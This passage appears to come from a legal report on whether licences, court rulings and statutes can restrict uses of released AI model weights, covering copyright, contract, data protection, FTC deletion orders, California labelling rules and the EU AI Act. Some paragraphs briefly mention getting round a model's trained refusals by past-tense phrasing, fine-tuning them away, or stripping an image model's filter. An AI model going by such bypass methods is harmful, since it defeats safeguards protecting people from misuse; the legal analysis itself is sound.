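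Under *MDY*, breaching a restriction infringes copyright only if the restriction is closely related to copying, but a contract claim escapes preemption only if the restriction is far removed from copying. B's failure to pass on the licence is closely related to copying, so without a copyright in the weights, A's contract claim over it is at risk of preemption. C's medical website is far removed from copying, so a contract claim over it would have a good chance of surviving, but A has no contract with C.

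*Vizio* offers A some help against B. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reported that in December 2023 the California court ruled that copyright law did not override the Conservancy's contract claim. A federal judge had reached the same view in 2022 when sending the case back to the state court. The reasoning was that a duty to hand over source code goes beyond anything copyright requires. A could argue that B's duty to include the medical ban does too. But these are trial-court rulings about ordinary software, whose copyright status is not in doubt, and they do not bind judges elsewhere.

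### Trade secrets and computer misuse

Weights can be a trade secret while a company keeps them on its own servers, but that protection generally ends when the company publishes them. Henderson and Lemley write that a trade secret claim over widely shared material would require an enforceable promise of secrecy. A gated download with such a promise might let the company sue the person who leaked the file, but it would probably not help against people who later found the file in public.

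The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law behind Meta's 2023 takedown notices, also bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. C broke no lock, because B had posted an open file. A user who fine-tunes a model to remove its trained refusals is a harder case. A might argue that the refusals are a lock, but users can get around some of them by putting a request in the past tense. In 2024 the Copyright Office said that bypassing such safeguards does not count as breaking a lock under this law.

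The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, also fits A's claim poorly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a vehicle database, using his valid login for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that part of the database. Henderson and Lemley apply this to a user who removes an image model's filter for sexual content. The developer has already given the user the entire model, so no part of it is off limits. If A kept the model on its own servers, someone who used a stolen password to reach it might well break this law.

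### Bans on training rival models

Developers often prohibit people from using a model's outputs to train competing models. Henderson and Lemley found such terms at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney and Microsoft, all for models available through the companies' own services. The licences for two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, contained similar bans. Meta dropped its ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama".

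Suppose A's licence contained such a ban, B posted a million of the model's answers online, and C trained a new model on them without downloading A's weights. A's case would be even weaker than before. Purely machine-made answers have no human author, and most developers assign any rights in them to the user anyway. C never agreed to the ban, and B may not have broken it, since developers generally let users share answers.

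BLOOM's licence is meant to close this gap by defining a model trained on BLOOM's answers as a derivative. That definition might bind someone who accepted the licence, but a contract cannot change what copyright law counts as a derivative work. The law requires substantial similarity to the original, and the new model's weights may look nothing like BLOOM's.

Henderson and Lemley consider the facts of *Genius* almost the same as those of a dispute over training on answers, since Genius also tried to control the reuse of text it did not own. Competition law adds obstacles. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's licence barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years. The court held that this was copyright misuse, so the company could not sue a customer who had copied its software. This doctrine may not apply directly without a copyright, but courts can also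 refuse to enforce contracts that restrict competition unreasonably.

A developer that wins a lawsuit over its licence terms could strengthen website owners' claims against it, because many developers train on text and images from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this is one reason Google had not sued companies for collecting videos from YouTube. They still expect developers to enforce bans on competition before bans on harassment, because competitors cost developers money.

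### Where the terms may still hold

A could argue that its engineers are authors because they decided what the model would learn from. It could cite an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. Like the photographer, A's engineers made their choices before the machine produced the result.

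Henderson and Lemley are sceptical of a similar argument, that weights are a protected compilation of their training data. American law protects a compilation only if its selection or arrangement is creative. Taking everything available on the web is not creative, and developers usually filter such data with automatic tools. Even if A had made creative choices, it would have to show that someone who copies the weights also copies the selection, which is rarely recognisable in them. The argument is more convincing for a small derivative whose developer wrote or chose a few thousand examples by hand, but a program still set the weights. Nobody can read a file of weights to decide whether it matches their idea, as the photographer could by looking at his portrait. A court might still side with A, and Henderson and Lemley call weights only "likely" to be unprotectable.

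Contracts with identifiable companies are more likely to be enforceable. Suppose B is a cloud provider instead of a hobbyist and has signed an agreement to pay A a share of its revenue. B can't deny having agreed, and A can show what it lost. Most courts hold that the Copyright Act doesn't expressly preempt a promise to pay, and Judge Alsup distinguished negotiated agreements from mass online terms. Henderson and Lemley accept that narrow terms may bind users who actually agreed to them. Restrictions like Moonshot AI's revenue condition for Kimi K3 should therefore be easier to enforce than bans on harassment, since a harasser has usually signed nothing.

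European law could help A in some respects. The EU's Database Directive of 1996 protects databases that took a substantial investment to assemble, even if the selection was not creative. This right is generally available only to makers based in the EU, and it could cover a training dataset that would get no protection in the United States. It fits weights poorly, because the directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight has no meaning without the others. On copyright, Henderson and Lemley cite a study of EU law by Begoña Gonzalez Otero that raised doubts similar to theirs about models. Britain's copyright act of 1988 is more favourable on paper, because it treats the person who arranged for a computer-generated work to be made as its author, but the British government consulted in 2024 on removing that provision.

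The contract claim against B would probably face fewer obstacles in the EU. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison website took flight data from the airline's site after accepting terms that prohibited this kind of commercial use. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the special database right protects a database, the Database Directive does not stop its owner from restricting its use by contract. National contract law still applies, including its rules on unfair terms. The contract would still not bind C, because *Ryanair* concerned a company that had accepted the terms.

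Restrictions can also influence people without a lawsuit, as happened when Meta sent a notice to the Heretic project. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that terms can be useful to developers even if courts would not enforce them. Restrictions have this influence partly because the law is unsettled, and obeying a licence may cost a company less than finding out in court whether it is valid.

But careful users may also obey terms that serve the public badly. Midjourney once warned users who knowingly infringed someone else's rights that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers were testing at the time whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney removed the warning after they objected that it discouraged such work. Henderson and Lemley also think that blanket bans on medical uses may do harm if they become widespread, so society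 might not want A to win against C.

They would rather legislators decided which uses to forbid, and are wary of laws that rely on private terms, such as California's requirement that developers revoke licences in certain cases. A statute could bind C even if C had accepted no terms. But it could not replace every licence restriction, because the American constitution's protection of free speech limits what legislators can do about some hate speech and disinformation. A private contract might restrict more of this speech, if courts enforced it.

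## Court rulings and regulators' orders on data used outside its purpose

A developer's licence may not bind people who never accepted it. But the people whose work or personal details went into the training data have rights that do not depend on that licence. The university in the earlier example might have a case against the laboratory that trained a model on its research-only conversations. To succeed against the furniture shop, the university would have to show that the limit on the data also applies to the model.

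### Getty Images and Stable Diffusion

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Stability acknowledged that pictures with Getty's watermark were in the LAION-5B training data, according to Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI*. But Getty had to drop much of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the infringing pictures Getty complained of.

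Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the weights themselves. British law forbids companies to import or distribute an "infringing copy" of a protected work if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this applied to weights trained abroad on its photographs.

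Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice rejected the claim in November 2025, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). She agreed with Getty that an infringing copy can be an electronic file with no physical form, but held that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip that held copyrighted data for a fraction of a second was an infringing copy only during that time. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights changed in response to Getty's photographs during training, but "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes her comparison of the file sizes, about 220 terabytes for the dataset and 3.44 gigabytes for the weights, which makes the weights roughly 64,000 times smaller.

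Getty had accepted that the model stored none of Getty's pictures. The judge recognised that image models can memorise some training images, but nobody had shown that this one had memorised any of Getty's. She therefore did not have to decide what would follow if it had.

The judge also considered what would follow if a higher court disagreed with her and found that the weights were an infringing copy. Every download to a computer in the UK would then be an import, and she thought there might have been millions of them. Using the model through Stability's website DreamStudio would not be an import, because the weights stayed on servers abroad. The law would therefore be stricter on released weights than on hosted access. British companies that kept a downloaded copy for business and had reason to believe it was infringing could also be liable, even if they had never accepted a licence.

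The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, calling the question one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025)). Getty was due to argue the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

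Getty won part of its trade mark claim, which concerned generated pictures carrying its watermark. Stability gave the court a voluntary undertaking about its future conduct, and the judge noted that all versions of the relevant models had been retired.

### Song lyrics in the weights

A week after the *Getty* judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of protected works. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over lyrics by nine authors. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The judges compared its answers with the originals and found the texts too long and complex to match by coincidence.

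OpenAI argued that its models hold only patterns learned from the training data as a whole. The court considered this irrelevant as long as the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model". The model often gave each next piece of the memorised lyrics a probability close to 100 per cent, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. It could therefore write out a song even though nobody could find the words by opening the model file.

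OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court held that the exception covers extracting information such as rules of grammar, but not keeping a whole song in the weights.

Taylor Wessing attributes the different outcomes in London and Munich mainly to the evidence, since GEMA proved memorisation and Getty did not try to. Under either court's reasoning, a data owner has no copyright claim against the weights if the model learned from a work but cannot reproduce it. Models probably cannot reproduce most of their training data. For a copyright claim against the weights, the university in the example would need to show that the model can reproduce its conversations, and proof that someone had used them commercially would not be enough.

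On 31 July 2026, the same Munich chamber ordered the American music generator Suno to stop storing six songs in its model, to stop offering that model in Germany, and to stop copying the songs for training in the United States (PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*). According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, this was the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can lead to liability in Germany. The chamber claimed jurisdiction over the American training on a ground open only to collecting societies such as GEMA, not to individual songwriters (Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*).

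Both companies run their models as a service, so the court can hold one organisation responsible for the weights, but obeying the orders is still difficult. The judges in the OpenAI case acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but left it to OpenAI to prevent further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests filtering the answers, or obtaining new licences and retraining for later versions. A filter would leave the lyrics in the weights, and GEMA could not tell from the answers alone whether OpenAI had removed a song's lyrics or only blocked them. The order's ban on storage applies to infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, so OpenAI might satisfy the ban by moving the model abroad.

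If the Munich court's reasoning is upheld, it could also apply to open-weight models. A company that runs one on a German server would be storing a copy of any song the model has memorised, regardless of what the model's licence permits, but GEMA would have to identify the company before it could take action.

OpenAI has appealed (GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*), and Suno was considering an appeal. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini model that infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). That opinion concerns a model's output, so it may not settle whether the weights are a copy.

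### LAION's research exception and Anthropic's pirated books

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures. LAION had done so to check that the picture matched its caption while building its dataset. German law lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining. Kneschke argued that LAION could not rely on this exception because Stability AI had helped pay for the dataset and a commercial product had come out of it.

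The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It held that LAION had collected the data for research and published it free of charge, and that companies' interest in the dataset did not change LAION's purpose. The research exception excludes organisations if a company has decisive influence over them and preferential access to their results, but Kneschke had not shown that this was true of LAION. The appeal court also ruled for LAION, on 10 December 2025, and allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. It held that LAION could also rely on the general mining exception, because the website that displayed the picture had banned automated copying in ordinary English, which a program could not be expected to understand in 2021.

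Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* points out that these rulings concern the collection of training data, and the Munich judges distinguished the Hamburg decision from their own case on the issue of memorisation. For photographers, this means that a research purpose can justify the copying without limiting what happens afterwards. LAION needed a research purpose to make its copies, but it did not have to restrict Stability AI to that purpose.

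Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, US District Judge Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly 480,000 books.

The settlement follows this distinction. Anthropic had to destroy the files it had taken from the pirate libraries and any copies of them, but it did not have to delete or retrain a model. The authors had little basis for asking it to, since the judge had found the training itself lawful. According to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*, the German court distinguished the Suno case from the American decisions because Suno's users could obtain close imitations of the songs.

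Anthropic had both the books and the weights on machines it controlled, so it could destroy either. Outsiders still largely have to take the company's word that no copy of the library remains. The settlement could have had the same terms even if Anthropic had released the weights, because it didn't require Anthropic to do anything to them.

### Personal data and purpose limitation

Data protection law restricts the purposes personal data can be used for, even when no licence does. Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for a specific, stated purpose and may not use it for an incompatible one.

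The software company in the example has records of late parcels and refunds, which customers provided to get their orders or their money back. Training a support chatbot on these records is fairly close to that purpose, but training a model that predicts for insurers which people are likely to make dishonest claims is not. To judge whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, the company has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, what customers would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect customers, and whether there are safeguards such as replacing names with codes. The GDPR treats further scientific research as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place, but it has no such presumption for a company that wants to turn research data into a product.

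The rule covers personal data, so its effect on a trained model depends on whether the model still contains any. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national data protection authorities, said in its *Opinion 28/2024* of December 2024 that a model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from its weights or obtain it by querying the model. Authorities have to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. This test is probably harder for open-weight models to pass, because an attacker can examine the weights for as long as they like without anyone noticing.

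If a developer trained a model unlawfully and personal data remains in it, an authority can impose a fine, restrict the model's use or order the developer to delete part of the dataset. If that is not enough, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. Another company that adopts the model is expected to take reasonable steps to check whether the developer broke the law.

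This lets an authority act against a company that never dealt with the original developer, which a licence owner often cannot do. But the authority cannot act against everyone who has the file, because the GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, and an EU authority has little practical power over a user in a country that does not cooperate.

The opinion is much more lenient if the model is anonymous. The developer may still have to answer for the training, but the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the earlier breach should not affect later use. Suppose the software company trains its model for insurers on the parcel records and removes every trace of individual customers from the model. Purpose limitation would have forbidden the training, but the model could still be used to score other people. As in the copyright cases, the restriction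 applies to the weights only to the extent that the data can be recovered from them. The insurer has to comply with the GDPR for any new person's details it enters, but the customers whose records were used for training have no say in how the model is used.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete models because they built them with data they should not have had or used. It has not made deletion depend on whether the data is still in the model.

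The FTC accused Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used photos from the app to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. A settlement the FTC finalized in 2021 required the company to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face data it had extracted without users' consent, and the models it had developed with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and pointed out that the FTC had let earlier offenders keep their algorithms.

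WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that it collected their data without properly informing parents or getting their consent. In 2022, WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged thousands of customers. In December 2023, the FTC banned the company from using such systems for surveillance for five years. It also ordered Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

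| Company | Who held the models | How the FTC could check deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Everalbum, which also sold face recognition to businesses | The company's sworn statement and later compliance reports |
| WW | WW and its subsidiary Kurbo | The company's sworn statement and later compliance reports |
| Rite Aid | Rite Aid and outside suppliers | Rite Aid's reports, with less direct control over the suppliers |

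A sworn statement is weaker evidence than an inspection, but an executive who lies in one risks prosecution, the company risks further penalties, and former employees may reveal the lie. Even an inspection could not prove that nobody had kept the weights on a spare drive. The FTC relied on the companies having more to lose than to gain from hiding a copy, which is plausible for a business with customers and a regulator watching it.

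Rite Aid's case shows that a deletion order is harder to enforce once several companies are involved. A supplier could delete whatever it had trained on Rite Aid's images and still keep its general face recognition model, if it had trained that model on other data. Someone also has to know which models were developed from the images an order covers. Everalbum could work that out from its own records, but the developer of a model several steps removed from the original might not know the images had ever existed.

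### NHS England's Foresight model

Foresight is a model that predicts what is likely to happen next in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London worked with NHS England, which runs England's health service, to train a national version on the records of about 57 million people. They built it by adapting Meta's Llama 2. The records had no names or addresses, but a detailed medical history can sometimes identify a person without them.

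Family doctors had agreed to share some of the records during the pandemic for Covid-19 planning and research, and the project was also approved for Covid-related research. But a model that learns to predict hospital admissions, heart attacks and hundreds of other events from these records has obvious uses beyond the pandemic. The dispute was about whether training it fitted the purpose for which the doctors had shared the data.

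A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said that NHS England had not consulted it and that the doctors' permission might not cover such a model. The committee wanted the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, to examine the project. NHS England said the work was legitimate Covid research, but paused it in mid-2025 while dealing with the complaint.

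The researchers could reasonably argue that their use was compatible with the original purpose, since British law, like the GDPR, favours further research. The doctors' narrower objection concerned the terms on which they had agreed to share the records. A broad legal exception for research does not necessarily override a specific promise to the people who supplied the data, and breaking that promise could make doctors less willing to share records in the next emergency.

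Unlike most of the models in the earlier cases, Foresight never left its owner's control. The researchers trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment, where approved users can work on records but not take them away, and staff check anything users want to export. NHS England could therefore stop the project by closing access, and a regulator that wanted the weights deleted would know where to find them.

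### A purpose limit for the model itself

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose that anyone who trains a model should have to define its purpose beforehand, and that the law should restrict the model to that purpose. The rule would apply even if neither the training data nor the weights contained personal data, because it is meant to close the gap that anonymous models leave in data protection law.

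Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's argument starts with how a model can affect people who were never in its training data. Suppose patients volunteer for a study of depression, and researchers use recordings of their voices to train a model that recognises the illness. An employer could run the same model on recorded job interviews. The volunteers lose nothing, because the weights don't reveal who they were, but the model trained on their data gives the employer power over the applicants. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that regulators should concentrate on the trained model, because possessing it gives this power. The volunteers' consent doesn't solve the problem, because they can't consent for the applicants.

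The proposal fits the depression model well because its developers know what it is for, but it is much harder to apply to a general language model. If the developer may state the purpose as "answering questions and writing text", nearly every use is allowed, while a narrow purpose would rule out most of the uses people want such a model for. Regulators could set a minimum level of detail, but they would then have to decide in advance which unplanned uses are worth having. For example, a model trained to find one disease in X-rays may turn out to detect another, and a strict rule would keep patients from benefiting at least until someone approved the new purpose.

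One could also object that the real problem is the employer's conduct, and that a law against screening applicants for depression would be simpler and would cover models trained on any data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier can fairly reply that legislators cannot foresee every harmful use, and that a limit set at training would cover the ones they missed. It would also place a duty on the developer before anyone was harmed.

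Enforcement remains the weakest part of the proposal. A statutory purpose limit would avoid the doubts about whether a licence binds someone who never accepted it, but the regulator would still have to discover that an employer was running the depression model on its own computers. The proposal makes more difference to models that stay with an identifiable organisation. It also makes more difference to the decision whether to release the weights, since a developer who must keep a model to one purpose would struggle to justify an unrestricted download.

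### One holder or thousands

If Getty wins its appeal, a court could order Stability AI to stop distributing the weights and to pay damages, and Stability could do both. Hugging Face would probably remove copies if Getty asked, and British companies might stop using the model once they had reason to believe it was infringing. That would matter commercially because Getty is mainly interested in businesses that might otherwise buy its pictures.

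As with the leaked LLaMA weights, the order would not remove copies from private computers, many of them outside the UK. Damages could discourage Stability and others from releasing such a model again, but would not retrieve the copies already downloaded.

The FTC and NHS England had an advantage because of how the models were kept, and they would have lost it once someone published the weights. A data owner who wants a whole model deleted therefore has to act before release, but courts rarely move that fast. Stable Diffusion became public in August 2022, Getty sent its letter of claim in January 2023, and the High Court gave judgment almost three years after that. Most data owners would not know they had a reason to hurry, because few developers list their training data.

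## Legislation that limits uses directly

A statute binds everyone in its territory, including people who never accepted a licence, which is one reason Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to private terms. Legislators have told developers how to enforce their licences, imposed duties that depend on an AI system's purpose, and banned particular harmful uses.

### California's revocation rule

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was meant to help people recognise synthetic media. It covered developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Their generators had to add a hidden label to all output, giving the developer, the system and the time of creation. A developer that licensed its generator to another company had to require by contract that the licensee keep the labelling feature. If the developer learned that a licensee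 had disabled the labels, it had to "revoke the license within 96 hours", and the licensee had to stop using the generator.

The statute itself required the licensee to stop, so the duty did not depend on anyone owning a copyright in the weights. But the rule fitted open-weight models badly. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, grants "irrevocable" permission, which a developer who had used that licence would have had to revoke.

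The 96-hour rule was in force for about eight weeks. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the start of the Act from January to 2 August 2026, and on 30 September SB 1000 replaced the rule with immediate effect. In the text published by CalMatters (2026), the new procedure starts when a developer knows that an "identifiable" licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies. The developer then has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A notified licensee has 96 hours to restore the labels or stop using the system, including any copy or modified version, and to report which it has done. If the licensee does neither or sends no report, the developer must tell the Attorney General.

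SB 1000 also changed who can be fined. Under the earlier version, government lawyers could seek only a court order and their legal costs from a licensee who kept using the system. The new text drops the separate rule for licensees and sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation for any violator. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the law now covers small developers because it no longer has a million-user threshold.

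Suppose a man in Fresno downloads an image generator and switches off the labels on his own computer. Ending his permission would not stop the program from working. The developer probably wouldn't know about him, and SB 1000 expressly exempts developers from monitoring or investigating their licensees. If he downloaded the weights without giving his name, he may not be "identifiable" either. The procedure is more useful against a company that has built an app on the generator. A competitor or journalist could notice that the app's pictures have no labels and tell the developer, who would then have to act.

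From 1 January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 853 will also forbid websites that offer weights for download to Californians from knowingly offering a generator that doesn't add the labels. The definition of these websites appears to cover Hugging Face and Civitai, which are much easier to supervise than all their users. The word "knowingly" leaves open how carefully a site has to check the thousands of derivatives people upload.

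Pictures from a compliant generator may still lose their labels. In a statement quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's author acknowledged that some labelling methods do not yet survive file compression or deliberate attacks.

### How the EU AI Act treats purpose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, education, credit and policing. The same language model can be part of a high-risk system or an ordinary one, depending on how the provider intends the system to be used.

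The Act does not apply to models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, as the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. These exemptions depend on what each person does with the model, so if a university trains a model for research and a company turns it into a product for sorting job applications, the university's exemption does not protect the company.

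Article 25 covers people who change a system's purpose. Suppose the software company in the earlier example sells its chatbot to furniture shops, and one customer adapts it to screen job applicants. The customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that go with it. The software company is no longer responsible for that version, but it has to give the customer information and technical help unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. A purpose restriction therefore has a legal effect even if the customer never accepted it as a contract, but it only relieves the software company of the duty to help and doesn't stop the customer from screening applicants.

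Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) set a different test for the model inside the system. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one only if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. As a rough threshold, the Commission suggests a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Stanford's three hours of fine-tuning for Alpaca would fall far below this, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. Someone who removes a model's refusals with little computing power would therefore usually have no duties as its provider, even if the change makes the model much easier to misuse.

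The guidelines also give some force to licences that exclude Europe, such as Tencent's. If a developer supplies a model abroad and clearly excludes its use in the EU, another company that builds it into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. Without the exclusion, the developer would be responsible.

Many of the Act's duties took effect only recently or have not yet taken effect. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley explains.

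| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
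| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The customer who screens job applicants will therefore not have to meet the high-risk rules until December 2027.

### A reason to drop restrictions

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and from appointing an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

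To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. Under the European Commission's guidelines, research-only and non-commercial licences fail this test, as do licences that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users or for particular commercial uses. The terms for MiniMax's M2.7 would clearly fail, and those for Kimi K3 probably would too.

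Behavioural-use clauses are more likely to be acceptable, because the Commission's guidelines allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. A ban on harassment would probably pass. BLOOM's ban on medical advice is more doubtful because it also rules out much useful work. Meta's ban on military use, which exempts governments Meta has chosen, would be hard to reconcile with the requirement not to discriminate. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it differently.

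A developer with a non-commercial licence can avoid some documentation requirements by lifting the restriction. This is a little odd, since the developer gives up control over the model and also has to tell regulators less about it. The Commission reasons that published weights and usage information already make a model fairly transparent.

The incentive is probably modest. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the developers of the most powerful open-weight models cannot gain it by adopting a freer licence. A university that publishes weights outside any commercial activity may not be placing a model on the market at all, in which case a research-only clause would not add to its obligations under the Act. That leaves mid-sized companies, and there is no good evidence that the exemption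 has led any of them to change a licence. When Google moved Gemma to Apache 2.0, it cited the needs of developers.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order them to recall a model from the market. A recall, like a takedown notice, would not reach copies of an open-weight model on private computers.

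### Prosecuting the deepfake websites

In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of sixteen websites that turned photographs of clothed people, including children, into realistic nude pictures. According to the complaint in *People v. Sol Ecom*, people had visited such sites more than 200 million times in six months.

The operators had adapted openly available image models. The City Attorney sued under California's law against unfair business practices, so he didn't need to rely on the models' licences. He asked for fines and a court order. Because he sued on behalf of the people of California, none of the women and girls in the pictures had to bring a case herself.

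By mid-2025, one operator, Briver LLC, had settled the suit for $100,000 and a permanent injunction, and about ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible from California. The outcome for the remaining operators is less clear.

Closing a website doesn't delete the model behind it, and an operator can reopen under another name. But most of the harm the California committee describes came from sites and apps that took no skill to use. Boys at several schools used them on photographs of their classmates. A fourteen-year-old who uploads a picture to a website may well not bother to install an image model and find the right derivative. A prosecutor can therefore reduce this kind of harm without controlling the weights, although a determined adult can still make the pictures at home.

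The Take It Down Act, a federal law from May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, including pictures made with AI. Since May 2026, social media sites and similar platforms have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The law applies regardless of which model produced the picture. It does less about someone who makes a deepfake but never shows it to anyone or threatens to.

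### Europe's ban on "nudifier" systems

The EU also regulates the companies that supply the tools. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the European market if its purpose is to make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without "significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A business that uses a system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make such images. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

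Before legislators settled the text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, warned that a ban could go too far for open-source AI. It argued that providers who had taken proper precautions should not be liable when others circumvented them. The final wording partly addresses this concern, since a provider with adequate safeguards does not break the ban.

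How the wording applies to open weights is still uncertain. A file of weights is not a system until someone adds the software to run it, so a developer who publishes only the weights may fall outside the ban. If the developer also supplies the software, much depends on what counts as a significant modification. A user who wants pictures of a particular actress can download a small LoRA file and load it in about a minute. A court might regard that as ordinary use, because people routinely load LoRAs, or as a modification, because it changes the weights the computer uses.

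The AI Act largely exempts individuals who use AI systems for purely personal purposes. Someone in France who makes a deepfake of a neighbour for his own amusement does not violate this ban, though he may be breaking French criminal law.

### Export controls on weights

Governments can also try to keep a model out of particular countries. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule left out open-weight models, and in May, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw it. American export controls generally don't cover technology that its owner has made available to everyone, so publishing a model's weights usually removes them from those controls.

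In June 2026, a directive from the department required Anthropic to have a licence before it gave any foreign person, even inside the United States, access to the hosted models Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide. Newer Fable models have since been publicly available.

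The directive was crude, but it took effect at once because Anthropic had not published the weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks from open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because a large model needs many of them and only a few companies make the best ones. But a limit on chips affects everything a laboratory does, so it cannot target only the forbidden uses of a model. It also does little about small models that run on an ordinary computer.

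### The American debate over open weights

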